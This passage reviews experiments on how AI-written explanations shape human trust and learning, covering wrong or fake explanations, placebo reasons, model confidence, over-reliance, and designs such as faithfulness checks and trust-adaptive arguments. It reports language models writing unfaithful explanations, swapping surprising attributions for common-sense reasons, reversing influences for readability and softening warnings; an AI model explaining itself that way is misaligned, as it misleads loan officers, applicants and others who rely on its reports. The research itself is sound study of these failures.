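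In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) focused on correct advice. They asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. One group had no help, and the others had the AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations. The researchers later tested how well participants classified buildings without any AI.

During the first stage, people performed worse with the AI when its explanations were wrong. If the advice is right, people can do worse only by following it less, so this is evidence that faulty explanations lead people to reject good results. Later, when they worked alone, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse. Spitzer and colleagues analysed how participants understood the task and found that these people had inferred flawed ways of telling the styles apart. They call this a misinformation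 effect.

Suppose an AI correctly tells a student that a church is Gothic but gives its round arches as the reason. Round arches are typical of the earlier Romanesque style, while Gothic arches are pointed. If she accepts the answer, she gets that church right. Later, without the AI, she sees a Romanesque church with round arches and calls it Gothic. Scoring only the answers she gave with the AI's help would miss that she had learned the wrong rule.

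Baer and colleagues object that experiments like these measure how well people perform with an AI, so a lower score might reflect reduced trust or reliance rather than a failure of understanding. This objection is fair for the first-stage scores, but it doesn't apply to the second stage, when participants had no advice to reject.

Alternatively, people given incorrect explanations may simply have missed a lesson that the group given correct explanations received. Their flawed strategies count against this, because missing a lesson gives people no particular reason to adopt a wrong rule. If they are also less able to do the task than the group that received advice without explanations, they have learned something false from the explanations.

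### False beliefs about the model

The architecture experiment tested beliefs about buildings. An applicant who is wrongly told that her income counted against her may also form a false belief about the bank's model and then predict its next decision incorrectly.

Baer and colleagues tested this kind of learning with 200 people and a simulated AI. The AI sorted line charts into two classes according to a feature in one stretch of the line, and a heat map was meant to show participants which stretch it had used. The charts were artificial, so no one could rely on knowledge of the subject. In four groups, the highlighted stretch overlapped with the real one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 charts, learning the answer after each, and then 20 more without feedback.

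People whose maps were 70% or 55% correct predicted the AI's answers less accurately than people with fully correct maps. The 55% group did no worse than the 70% group, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. This suggests that people can tolerate some error before their understanding suffers, although the experiment doesn't show exactly how much. The percentages measure overlap on a chart, so they can't be converted into an acceptable number of wrong signs in a loan letter.

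Less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect maps, only some participants did much better than chance. Some people predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used. A loan officer could similarly learn to predict a model's refusals while being wrong about the reasons for them.

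Participants' self-reported ratings correlated with their actual scores only when the maps were fully correct. If this exploratory result holds up, asking readers whether they understand a model will be least informative when its explanations are faulty.

### Fake reasons for a headline

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust an assistant less when its explanation is deliberately false in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline. For each of two articles, participants saw 11 suggestions one at a time, most of them written by GPT-3.5. Some suggestions came with explanations, and for some of these the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to invent a completely fake explanation that differed from the logic it had actually followed.

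Participants rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 after each suggestion. The ratings were generally close to 4 and did not differ significantly between types of response (p = .60). But when participants ranked several responses side by side, the types differed clearly, with fake explanations ranked below those that GPT-3.5 had presented as its real reasons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading replies by comparing them with others, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply.

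The ratings may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference, since almost everything scored about 4 out of 5. They also failed to distinguish suggestions with explanations from suggestions without any, even though people had clear preferences when they ranked the suggestions.

It is also unclear what people were responding to when they ranked the responses. They couldn't see how GPT-3.5 had produced a headline, so they couldn't directly judge whether an explanation was faithful. They may have disliked an odd or irrelevant reason, or the headline itself, which could differ between types of response. An explanation that is wrong by accident may sound more sensible than one invented on request. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly real reasons may not have been faithful either.

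Fake explanations still ranked above a response that only claimed the assistant had thought deeply about the headline. This was a weak comparison, because participants commented that such claims made them less trusting.

A headline can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about cases where the result is correct. It is most useful for understanding how people normally see explanations, which is one at a time. A loan applicant whose letter says her income counted against her doesn't also get a version saying it counted in her favour.

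### Rejecting a good result or learning something false

More experiments address the first harm, but their results conflict. Faulty heat maps made no significant difference to age guesses, while incorrect explanations worsened people's performance when they received correct advice about buildings. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the AI's advice was accurate. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any, although the researchers had been concerned that such explanations could create unwarranted trust. Participants tended to go with their own intuition.

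Much of this disagreement could come from how visible the errors were and how easily people could judge the result themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers were warier of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. They would likewise be warier of a right answer with a badly written explanation.

The second harm, false learning, has better evidence, though from fewer experiments. Spitzer and colleagues took the AI away and found that people were worse at the task. Baer and colleagues controlled how wrong the explanations were and found that people understood the model less well. False learning is also the more likely harm for explanations of attributions, because readers usually can't see the error that would make them suspicious.

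Experts should be less likely to reject a correct result because of a poor explanation, since they can often confirm the result themselves. The bird experiment supports this, but participants in the X-ray experiment had medical training and still did worse when correct advice came with poor explanations.

There is less evidence about how expertise affects false learning. Spitzer and colleagues chose a task that required no prior knowledge, and Baer and colleagues designed theirs so that prior knowledge couldn't help. An architect presumably wouldn't believe that round arches make a church Gothic, and an experienced loan officer might question a letter that counts a steady income against an applicant.

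A loan officer can understand lending without knowing how the bank's model works. When language models explain another model's output, they tend to replace surprising attributions with common-sense reasons. If the bank's model counted a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour but the explanation lists it as a point against him, the officer's experience will make the false reason more convincing.

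## Why does explanatory text raise confidence?

If a loan officer trusts a refusal more after reading the narrative, the reasons in it may have persuaded her. But she may also be responding to the mere presence of reasons, to the length or smoothness of the text, or to a feeling that she now understands the model. Or she may be no more confident than before, and accept the refusal because checking it would take too long. These causes predict different things:

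| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Presence of a reason | An empty reason raises trust about as much as a real one |
| Length and fluency | Longer or smoother text raises trust even if it adds nothing useful |
| Illusion of understanding | People overrate how well they understand the model, and trust it less after trying to explain it |
| Cost of checking | People accept more wrong results when checking is hard or accuracy pays little |

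### Reasons without content

In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a copying machine to let someone else go first. Some people heard an empty reason, "because I need to make copies". According to You On AI's *Placebic Information*, they agreed nearly as often as people who heard a real reason, and significantly more often than people who heard none.

Empty explanations seem to work only for small favours. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the finding as applying to minor inconveniences, and reports Langer's view that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. An empty explanation should therefore work on someone skimming a low-stakes recommendation, but not on someone with cause to read closely.

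Placebo explanations have had mixed effects in the AI experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review. In Eiband and colleagues' small study of a nutrition app, placebos raised trust as much as real explanations did. Pias and colleagues found that placebos made people agree with a classifier much more often than no explanation did. But in Bingjie Liu's experiment, placebos increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a person rather than a machine. If that is right, an empty reason in a letter signed by the bank may raise trust more than the same words labelled as computer-generated.

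Shymanski and colleagues ran their own test with 189 people, who had to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. In ten practice cases, everyone chose an age and then saw the best one according to a calculator. A third of them saw nothing else, a third also saw a placebo explanation, and a third also saw a useful explanation that reflected how the calculator works. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for a bonus.

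In the team's earlier chess experiment, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the placebo explanation for one puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the computer had recommended the move. The useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

In the Social Security test, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebos (p = .0025). Placebos gave no detectable benefit over no explanation (p = .47). Yet people rated the useful explanations and the placebos as equally satisfying.

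This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to show whether people learned anything from an explanation. It is weaker evidence about trust in a result, because participants saw the correct answer after every practice case and had nothing to doubt. With 63 people in each group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a difference in satisfaction of up to about half a standard deviation.

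*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust in a system rose whether people got explanations as rules, visuals or ordinary language. All three formats presumably gave people real information, so the result doesn't show whether trust rose because of that information or just because there was an explanation.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured readers' confidence by having 301 people read language models' explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

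The researchers compared readers' estimates with the model's confidence, a number that users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

One comparison concerned calibration, or whether answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The researchers sorted the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

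$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Here conf is the average confidence in a group and acc is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose readers gave half of the answers 90% confidence, but only 60% of those were right. They gave the other half 50% confidence, and 50% of those were right. The calibration error would be half of 0.30 plus half of zero, or 0.15. For all three models, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

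The other comparison was about discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be because training on human preferences rewards long, convincing explanations, or because a model that has already produced an answer simply generates text that fits it.

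In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest texts gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference.

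This is the clearest evidence that explanatory text can raise confidence without giving readers a better basis for it. However, the long explanations contained more arguments as well as more words, so people may have responded to either, and the researchers didn't vary fluency separately. They think readers processed the text shallowly and used its length as a cue. That would fit the chart experiment by Truss and colleagues, where trust rose even though many people must have skimmed the text.

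### Wording that matches the model's confidence

How sure the explanation sounded also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the text began "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure", and highest with "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They included only the judgements where the wording a reader saw happened to match it.

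In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination were both better than with the models' default explanations. This would be expected if readers pay attention to the wording, since matched wording passes on some of the model's own information. People who regularly used a system with matched wording might learn to rely on it more. Participants in the experiment had no reason to, because the wording they saw varied regardless of the model's confidence.

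Matched wording didn't lead to better answers, since knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better one. Participants given multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence would often still make it sound too sure. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

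Prompting a model to express doubt can also make it produce false reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterwards. When prompted to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### An illusion of understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one works. After trying, people rated their understanding lower, because they had mistaken being familiar with a device for knowing how it works.

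AI researchers have borrowed the idea to explain why people feel they understand a model after reading about a few of its predictions. A loan officer who reads that a short credit history raised an applicant's risk may feel she knows how the model works. But if someone asked her what it would predict for an applicant with a three-year history and a loan of 10,000, she would probably find that she couldn't say.

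The closest AI counterpart is an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which Shymanski and colleagues summarise. People who received explanations of individual predictions overrated their understanding of the model, and their ratings fell after they took a test on it. The drop supports the idea that explanations can create an illusion of understanding, but the ratings could also have fallen because a hard test made people doubt themselves.

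Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated knowledge they already had, whereas readers of AI explanations have just received new information, some of which may be useful. More importantly, overrating one's understanding of a model is different from being too confident in its prediction. To link the two, researchers would need to ask some readers to explain the model before judging its prediction, then check whether their trust in the prediction falls along with their sense of understanding. Without that evidence, the illusion of explanatory depth is a plausible but not established cause of high trust ratings.

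### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check a result by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

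The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and seemed to improve accuracy. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it, but in a large maze, following the path to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than finding a solution.

The explanation had to be easy to use. When the researchers wrote the path out as directions ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect an impossible path could reject the answer itself, so this result is less impressive than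 it sounds.

Pay mattered too. People solving the largest mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

To see why accepting a suggestion without checking can be reasonable, suppose an AI is right with probability $p$, a correct answer is worth $B$, and checking costs $c$ and always leads to the correct answer. Someone who accepts the suggestion can expect to gain $pB$, and someone who checks it gains $B - c$. Checking is worthwhile only if

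$$(1-p)B > c$$

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking is worth 10 cents for the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent for the smaller, one-cent bonus. At the participants' basic pay of 20 cents a minute, these amounts equal 30 seconds of work and about half a second, which is too short to check a 50-by-50 maze. A participant who accepted every suggestion for the one-cent bonus would count as completely over-reliant by the usual measure, but she would be using her time sensibly.

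Skipping a check can be reasonable for the person deciding and still harm someone else. A loan officer with forty files to clear may gain little by checking a refusal, but an applicant who would have repaid the loan could lose it. The officer's choice also depends on her estimate of $p$, the probability that the model is right. If a fluent explanation makes her think the model is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, she will check less often than she would if she knew the true figure.

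Unlike a loan narrative, the explanation in the maze experiments always showed whether the suggestion was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on SHAP values may reveal little about whether a prediction is right. They also inferred effort from the size of the maze and the kind of explanation, rather than measuring it while people solved the mazes.

### Opposed effects of the same explanation

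An explanation might help people check a result but also make them less inclined to. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their minds. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

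The researchers then analysed how these ratings related to switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In standardised units, the link with perceived transparency has three parts:

$$\underbrace{0.173}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}}$$

One interpretation is that transparency helps people resist wrong advice, but also makes the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the decision, and that these effects outweigh the benefit. The effect on responsibility is consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, since they have less to gain from checking a decision that doesn't feel like theirs.

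The data support only part of this account. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. But the researchers controlled only who received explanations, and receiving them correlated weakly with trust (0.097), responsibility (0.100) and switches to wrong answers (0.105). With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

The opposed effects come from ratings that participants gave after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it as competent to justify doing so. The evidence for a direct benefit of transparency is also weak. People who rated the AI as more transparent switched to wrong answers slightly more often, and the relationship reverses only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant (p = .045). Perceived transparency and trust correlated at 0.77, so their effects are hard to separate.

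### Which causes the experiments can separate

In the maze experiments, over-reliance changed with the difficulty of checking and the reward for accuracy, which is evidence that it isn't an unavoidable bias. However, the effort of checking can't by itself explain why text raises confidence. If it did, an explanation that doesn't make checking easier would leave acceptance unchanged, as the written directions did. But *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in which explanations improved diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Something in those explanations probably made the advice more convincing.

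Better checking doesn't explain the effect of longer text either, since readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues became more confident without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It is unclear what raised their confidence, because going from a bare statement to a short explanation added a reason, some content and about 20 words all at once. Separating these effects would require comparing the real explanation with a placebo of the same length. The placebo test with language-model judges didn't settle the question, partly because its placebos contained some relevant information.

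The written maze directions didn't make people accept more wrong suggestions, which is some evidence against the idea that an explanation raises confidence merely by being present. However, a list of turns hardly looks like a reason, and the researchers had designed the task to minimise the influence of trust.

Raising the stakes doesn't show which cause is responsible. A larger bonus should make people read more carefully if they accept empty reasons only when little is at stake, as Langer proposed, but also if they skip checking because it takes effort. An illusion of understanding is also hard to distinguish from the effect of a long or empty explanation, because any of the three could produce high ratings of both understanding and trust.

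## Which designs reduce misplaced trust?

A bank can check a narrative before anyone reads it, or change what the loan officer sees and when she sees it. Each of these designs addresses a different failure:

| Design | Failure it addresses | Tested on people? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that reject unsupported text | The text departs from the decision record | No | Developers must write the reasons by hand |
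| Writing, criticising and revising | The text departs from the attributions | No | Extra model calls |
| Separate warning about unusual inputs | The model meets a case unlike its training data | Only indirectly | False alarms |
| Source numbers beside the text | Readers can't check a claim | Yes | Readers' attention |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | People accept wrong results without thinking | Yes | Time and lower ratings |
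| Help that depends on trust | People trust the system too little or too much | Yes | Constant trust ratings |

### Rules for rejecting a text

Developers often check only that a language model's output contains the expected fields and that each holds the right type of data. *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations* shows an output that passes such a check, with "ALLOW" in the decision field and "Approved due to sufficient historical behavior trends" in the explanation field. The explanation sounds like something a bank would write, but nothing in the decision record supports it.

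The team's software therefore also requires each explanation to match the recorded decision, mention every uncertainty tag, and add no entity, threshold or justification that is not in the inputs or the listed reasons.

The example fails the third rule because it mentions "historical behavior trends". It would fail all three if checked against the record of the applicant whose form left out the length of her credit history, since that record shows a deferred decision and has the tag "unknown".

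Ordinary code can easily apply the first two rules by comparing two fields and searching for a tag. The third rule is harder to apply because a language model can build a new reason from permitted words. "The loan is large for someone on a low income" mentions only inputs that the record lists, but the record doesn't say that her income is low. The article names a function that enforces the rules but doesn't show how that function recognises a new reason.

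The article's sample test doesn't show that the software rejects invented facts, although its name suggests that it checks for this. The test only generates an explanation and requires the software to accept it, so software that accepted everything would pass. The article also gives no figures for how many sound explanations the rules reject. A bank could limit the harm from wrongful rejections by printing the listed reasons unchanged whenever an explanation fails.

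### Writing, criticising and revising

SHAP narratives allow more exact checks, because the table gives a rank, a sign and a value for every input. He and Martens used these checks to correct narratives as well as to score them. The extractor and ordinary code find the errors, and the language model that wrote the narrative then uses this feedback to revise it. Neither that model nor the extractor needs special training, unlike the translator in Kim and Lee's experiment.

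The researchers varied the feedback. The simplest version identifies for the writer only which inputs contain errors and whether each error concerns rank, sign or value. Other versions add instructions for fixing the errors, such as moving a sentence or reversing an influence. Two versions also have a coherence critic, a language model that suggests how to make the text flow better.

All versions started from the same 100 narratives, which covered school results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek-V3 had written four batches, and the researchers chose the worst to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one reported error changed as follows:

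| Feedback to the writer | Before revision | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and type of each error | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Instructions summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Instructions written by code | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Summarised instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Code-written instructions and coherence advice | 30 | 22 | 25 |

In the best version, the share of correct signs rose from 95.8% to 100%, and the share of correct ranks from 90.5% to 99.0%. The loop also corrected narratives in which the writer had replaced a surprising attribution with common sense.

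Claude did best with the least detailed feedback, probably because it could look up the right answer in the table. Weaker models needed more detail. Mistral Medium 3.1 left 21 faulty narratives when given only the location and type of each error, but 5 when given instructions written by code. For Llama 3.3 70B, the counts were 23 and 12.

Some of the remaining errors were the extractor's mistakes rather than the narratives', because it sometimes got the order wrong when a narrative called one influence "slight" and another "minor". In the simplest version, Claude's revisions replaced some of these words with phrases such as "second most impactful", which the extractor could rank correctly. People would probably find that wording clearer too.

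The coherence critic undid much of the benefit. It suggested putting all the favourable factors together, which changed their ranking, and sometimes suggested reversing an influence so that it made more sense. With Mistral Medium 3.1, the share of correct ranks fell from about 90% to 75% after two revisions. A developer who adds an editor to make narratives more readable should therefore rerun the faithfulness check after the editor has finished.

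The loop is cheap to run. All five versions on the 100 narratives cost €10.70 with Claude, €4.70 with GPT-5 and €0.60 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, or about 2 cents, 1 cent and a tenth of a cent per narrative for each version. He and Martens also had five models vote on which claims each narrative contained. This left only one faulty narrative in Claude's best version, but tripled the cost. Voting made the results worse for some versions run with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which extracted difficult claims better than the models that could outvote it.

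The figure of three faulty narratives in 100 may be too low, because the extractor that guided the revisions also counted the errors. He and Martens checked the extractor for false alarms but not for faulty narratives it had passed. Suppose it missed three faulty narratives at the start. The loop would not revise them, so if the system reported three faulty narratives at the end, there would actually be six. The code also compares only ranks, signs and values, so an invented reason can remain after every revision.

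### A wrong result that passes every check

Both designs treat the record or the table as correct. If the clerk typed one year of credit history instead of eleven, a narrative saying "one year" passes, while the loop would send a narrative with the true figure back for correction. He and Martens likewise assume that the SHAP values are faithful to the predictive model, so an error in those values passes too.

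Replaying a decision doesn't show whether it was right, because a system that repeats its mistake produces the same record. Khatchadourian found a correlation of −0.11 between repeatability and accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31) across 21 combinations of model and task, using more than 4,700 runs. This is no evidence that more repeatable systems are more accurate, but 21 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

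To catch a wrong result, the bank needs evidence from outside the record, such as the original form, the training data or someone who knows the applicant.

### A warning outside the narrative

Software can store the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and display a warning when a new case falls outside that range. In the electricity experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the language-model judges missed most of the altered cases. This check would have flagged all of them, because the altered figures for the previous week lay a fifth beyond the extremes in the data.

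Real cases are often less obvious. A flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms is strange, but neither number is unusual on its own. To catch it, software would have to measure how far the combination is from the cases in the training data.

Ordinary code should generate the warning and place it above the narrative. A language model asked to include a warning might soften it or explain it away, as GPT-4o did when it advised readers to trust forecasts because the forecasting model was accurate on average. Readers who skim may also miss a warning in the last sentence. These are reasons to expect a separate warning to work better, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't test one.

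The closest test on people is an experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Showing participants the model's formula caused harm, but a note about the apartment's odd layout essentially removed it.

Other warnings have been less successful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with three interventions meant to improve people's reliance on language models. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Warnings that appear only for unusual inputs are more informative about the case at hand, because a warning that accompanies every answer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

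Even a warning that flags the right cases can make people reject good results. Suppose, as in the earlier example of clustered errors, that one case in ten is unusual and the model is right in 45% of those. If the warning flagged every unusual case and no others, an officer who threw out all the flagged results would avoid 5.5 wrong results in every 100 cases but lose 4.5 right ones. She would do better to treat the warning as a reason to check the file.

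### Source numbers beside each sentence

Readers can check a narrative more easily if they can see where each claim comes from. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models insert references to table fields as they wrote. Software can use these references to show the source of each phrase. In a study with people, the researchers found that the references can make checking more efficient.

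In the loan narrative, "a credit history of only one year" could link to the table's entry for credit history. The officer could check that the narrative matches the table, and an applicant who saw the entry might notice the clerk's mistake. But the link must also show the SHAP value with its sign. Otherwise, a sentence wrongly stating that income counted against the applicant could link to their real income and look well supported.

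People don't always use the evidence they have. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. Printing numbers beside the sentence would at least save readers a click. Readers may also take the link itself as proof, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Developers can also mark the claims in which a model has low confidence. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for checking claims against research papers, cites one laboratory study in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting confidence helped people catch errors. However, Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that only some kinds of uncertainty information help.

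### Deciding before seeing the advice

All of these displays depend on people stopping to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making them do so, called cognitive forcing. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each by estimating how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar it would taste.

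One group had no AI. Two groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three groups faced some obstacle:

- They chose for themselves first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

Taken together, these obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

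People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. They found those designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. A bank that chose software based on its loan officers' preferences might therefore reject the design that best protected them from mistakes.

On average, the obstacles helped people more if they were more motivated to do demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The officers most inclined to accept a recommendation without thinking may therefore gain the least.

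An officer who decides before seeing the model's advice forms her own opinion first, and a disagreement gives her a reason to read the explanation. But she may still abandon a right answer. Everyone in the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju decided first, yet those who saw explanations usually abandoned a right answer when the model was wrong. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice immediately, but the experiment didn't test this.

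These designs take time. A 30-second wait on each of forty files would add 20 minutes, and deciding every case before seeing the advice would probably take longer. They may also lead people to reject good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* warns that such designs can change how much people rely on a system without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Help that depends on the user's trust

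In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried intervening only when people's trust in a system was very low or very high. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants made an initial decision, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

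The trust ratings predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the next experiments, people whose trust was below 5 saw a short argument for the AI's answer. People whose trust was above 8 saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, much like the opposing half of the two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

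When trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced rejections of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the opposing arguments reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using each kind of argument when appropriate worked better overall than using only one kind.

Showing the same arguments every time was less useful. Always showing supporting arguments made doctors' decisions less accurate than showing none. When the AI was overconfident, always showing opposing arguments made laypeople with high trust do worse.

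Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays on the science questions. A compulsory 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. For people with low trust, showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice didn't help. The message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning. People who saw the supporting arguments couldn't answer for 15 seconds. Since the pause worked without added text, some of the benefit of those arguments may also have come from waiting.

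In a final test, the language model Llama 3.1 8B replaced the simulated AI. It generated ten lines of reasoning for each science question and recommended the most common answer. When trust was low, people saw reasoning for that answer, and when trust was high, they saw reasoning for the other answer if any of the ten had reached it. These results cover cases where the person had first disagreed with the model:

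| | No intervention | Help that depended on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Srinivasan and Thomason also add the share of right advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted, across both low and high trust. With $H$ and $F$ again as the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow, this total is

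$$(1 - H) + F = 1 - (H - F)$$

The total fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap between $H$ and $F$ grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People therefore became better at telling right advice from wrong, an improvement that most of the other interventions have not shown. But each group had only 30 people, and the researchers report no significance test for these figures.

The opposing arguments in this test may have worked partly because of when they appeared. People saw one only when the ten lines of reasoning did not all lead to the same answer, so they could infer that the model was less than certain. They could also have learned this from the model's confidence figure.

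Another weakness of the comparisons is that the low-trust moments in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or problems. A person's trust late in the session depends on what happened earlier, including any arguments they saw.

The design would be hard to use in a bank. Participants rated their trust after every problem and always learned the right answer, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI instead of asking people to rate it. The best of five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust, and none was good at detecting when trust was low or high.

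Giving reasons only to some people also raises ethical and legal problems. The researchers warn that a system that models users' trust could manipulate them, and recommend telling users about the system. In the United States, a loan applicant is entitled to the reasons for a refusal. The bank could vary the arguments it shows the loan officer, but it couldn't use the applicant's trust to decide whether to give her the reasons.
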